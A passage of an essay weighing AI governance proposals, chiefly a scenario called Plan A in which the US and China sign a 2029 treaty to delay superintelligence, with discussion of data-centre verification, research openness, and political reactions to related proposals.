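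Mowshowitz describes a useful test for any such plan in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A plan fails if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A halt of a few months with a published list of security work and a review date would do better on the second condition than an open-ended halt.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, about a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. Superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The paper presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

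Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, so every country can see what the others are doing and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two governments also deliberately set up "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either could destroy the other's AI data centres in response to cheating. The authors wrote a detailed story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, a plausible world in which they succeed. They invite readers to look for the points where their own plan fails.

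In Plan A, the treaty is signed in 2029. That would probably be too late on Kokotajlo's estimate from November, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than not before that year. The authors say they want something like the plan soon and chose 2029 because the story needed a date. But such a treaty requires ways to check what happens inside data centres, and hardly anybody is working on them yet. Funding that work costs little and would make the treaty possible sooner, so even a government that thinks Plan A is unrealistic has some reason to pay for it.

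Publishing all research also conflicts with Christiano's plan to protect it. Open research would remove much of the reason to spy and make it harder for a small group to gain control of superintelligence in secret. But it would also give any hidden project the best methods in the world, so the deal would depend heavily on finding hidden data centres. It makes more sense to keep research secret while the race continues and publish it once inspectors can find most of the chips. If a government published everything before setting up inspections, hidden projects could use the best methods before inspectors were able to find them.

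If fast progress was never coming, Plan A would still have required companies to give up trade secrets and governments to run a huge inspection effort, and it would have put both countries' data centres at risk of attack during a crisis. The loss of economic growth might be smaller than it sounds. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, as long as there were enough data centres to run it. But the article also says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest.

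The reaction to Amodei's milder proposal in September supports that doubt. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reason for rejecting it, that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's second essay credits the White House with setting up. The hotline costs very little and would be useful whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2047.
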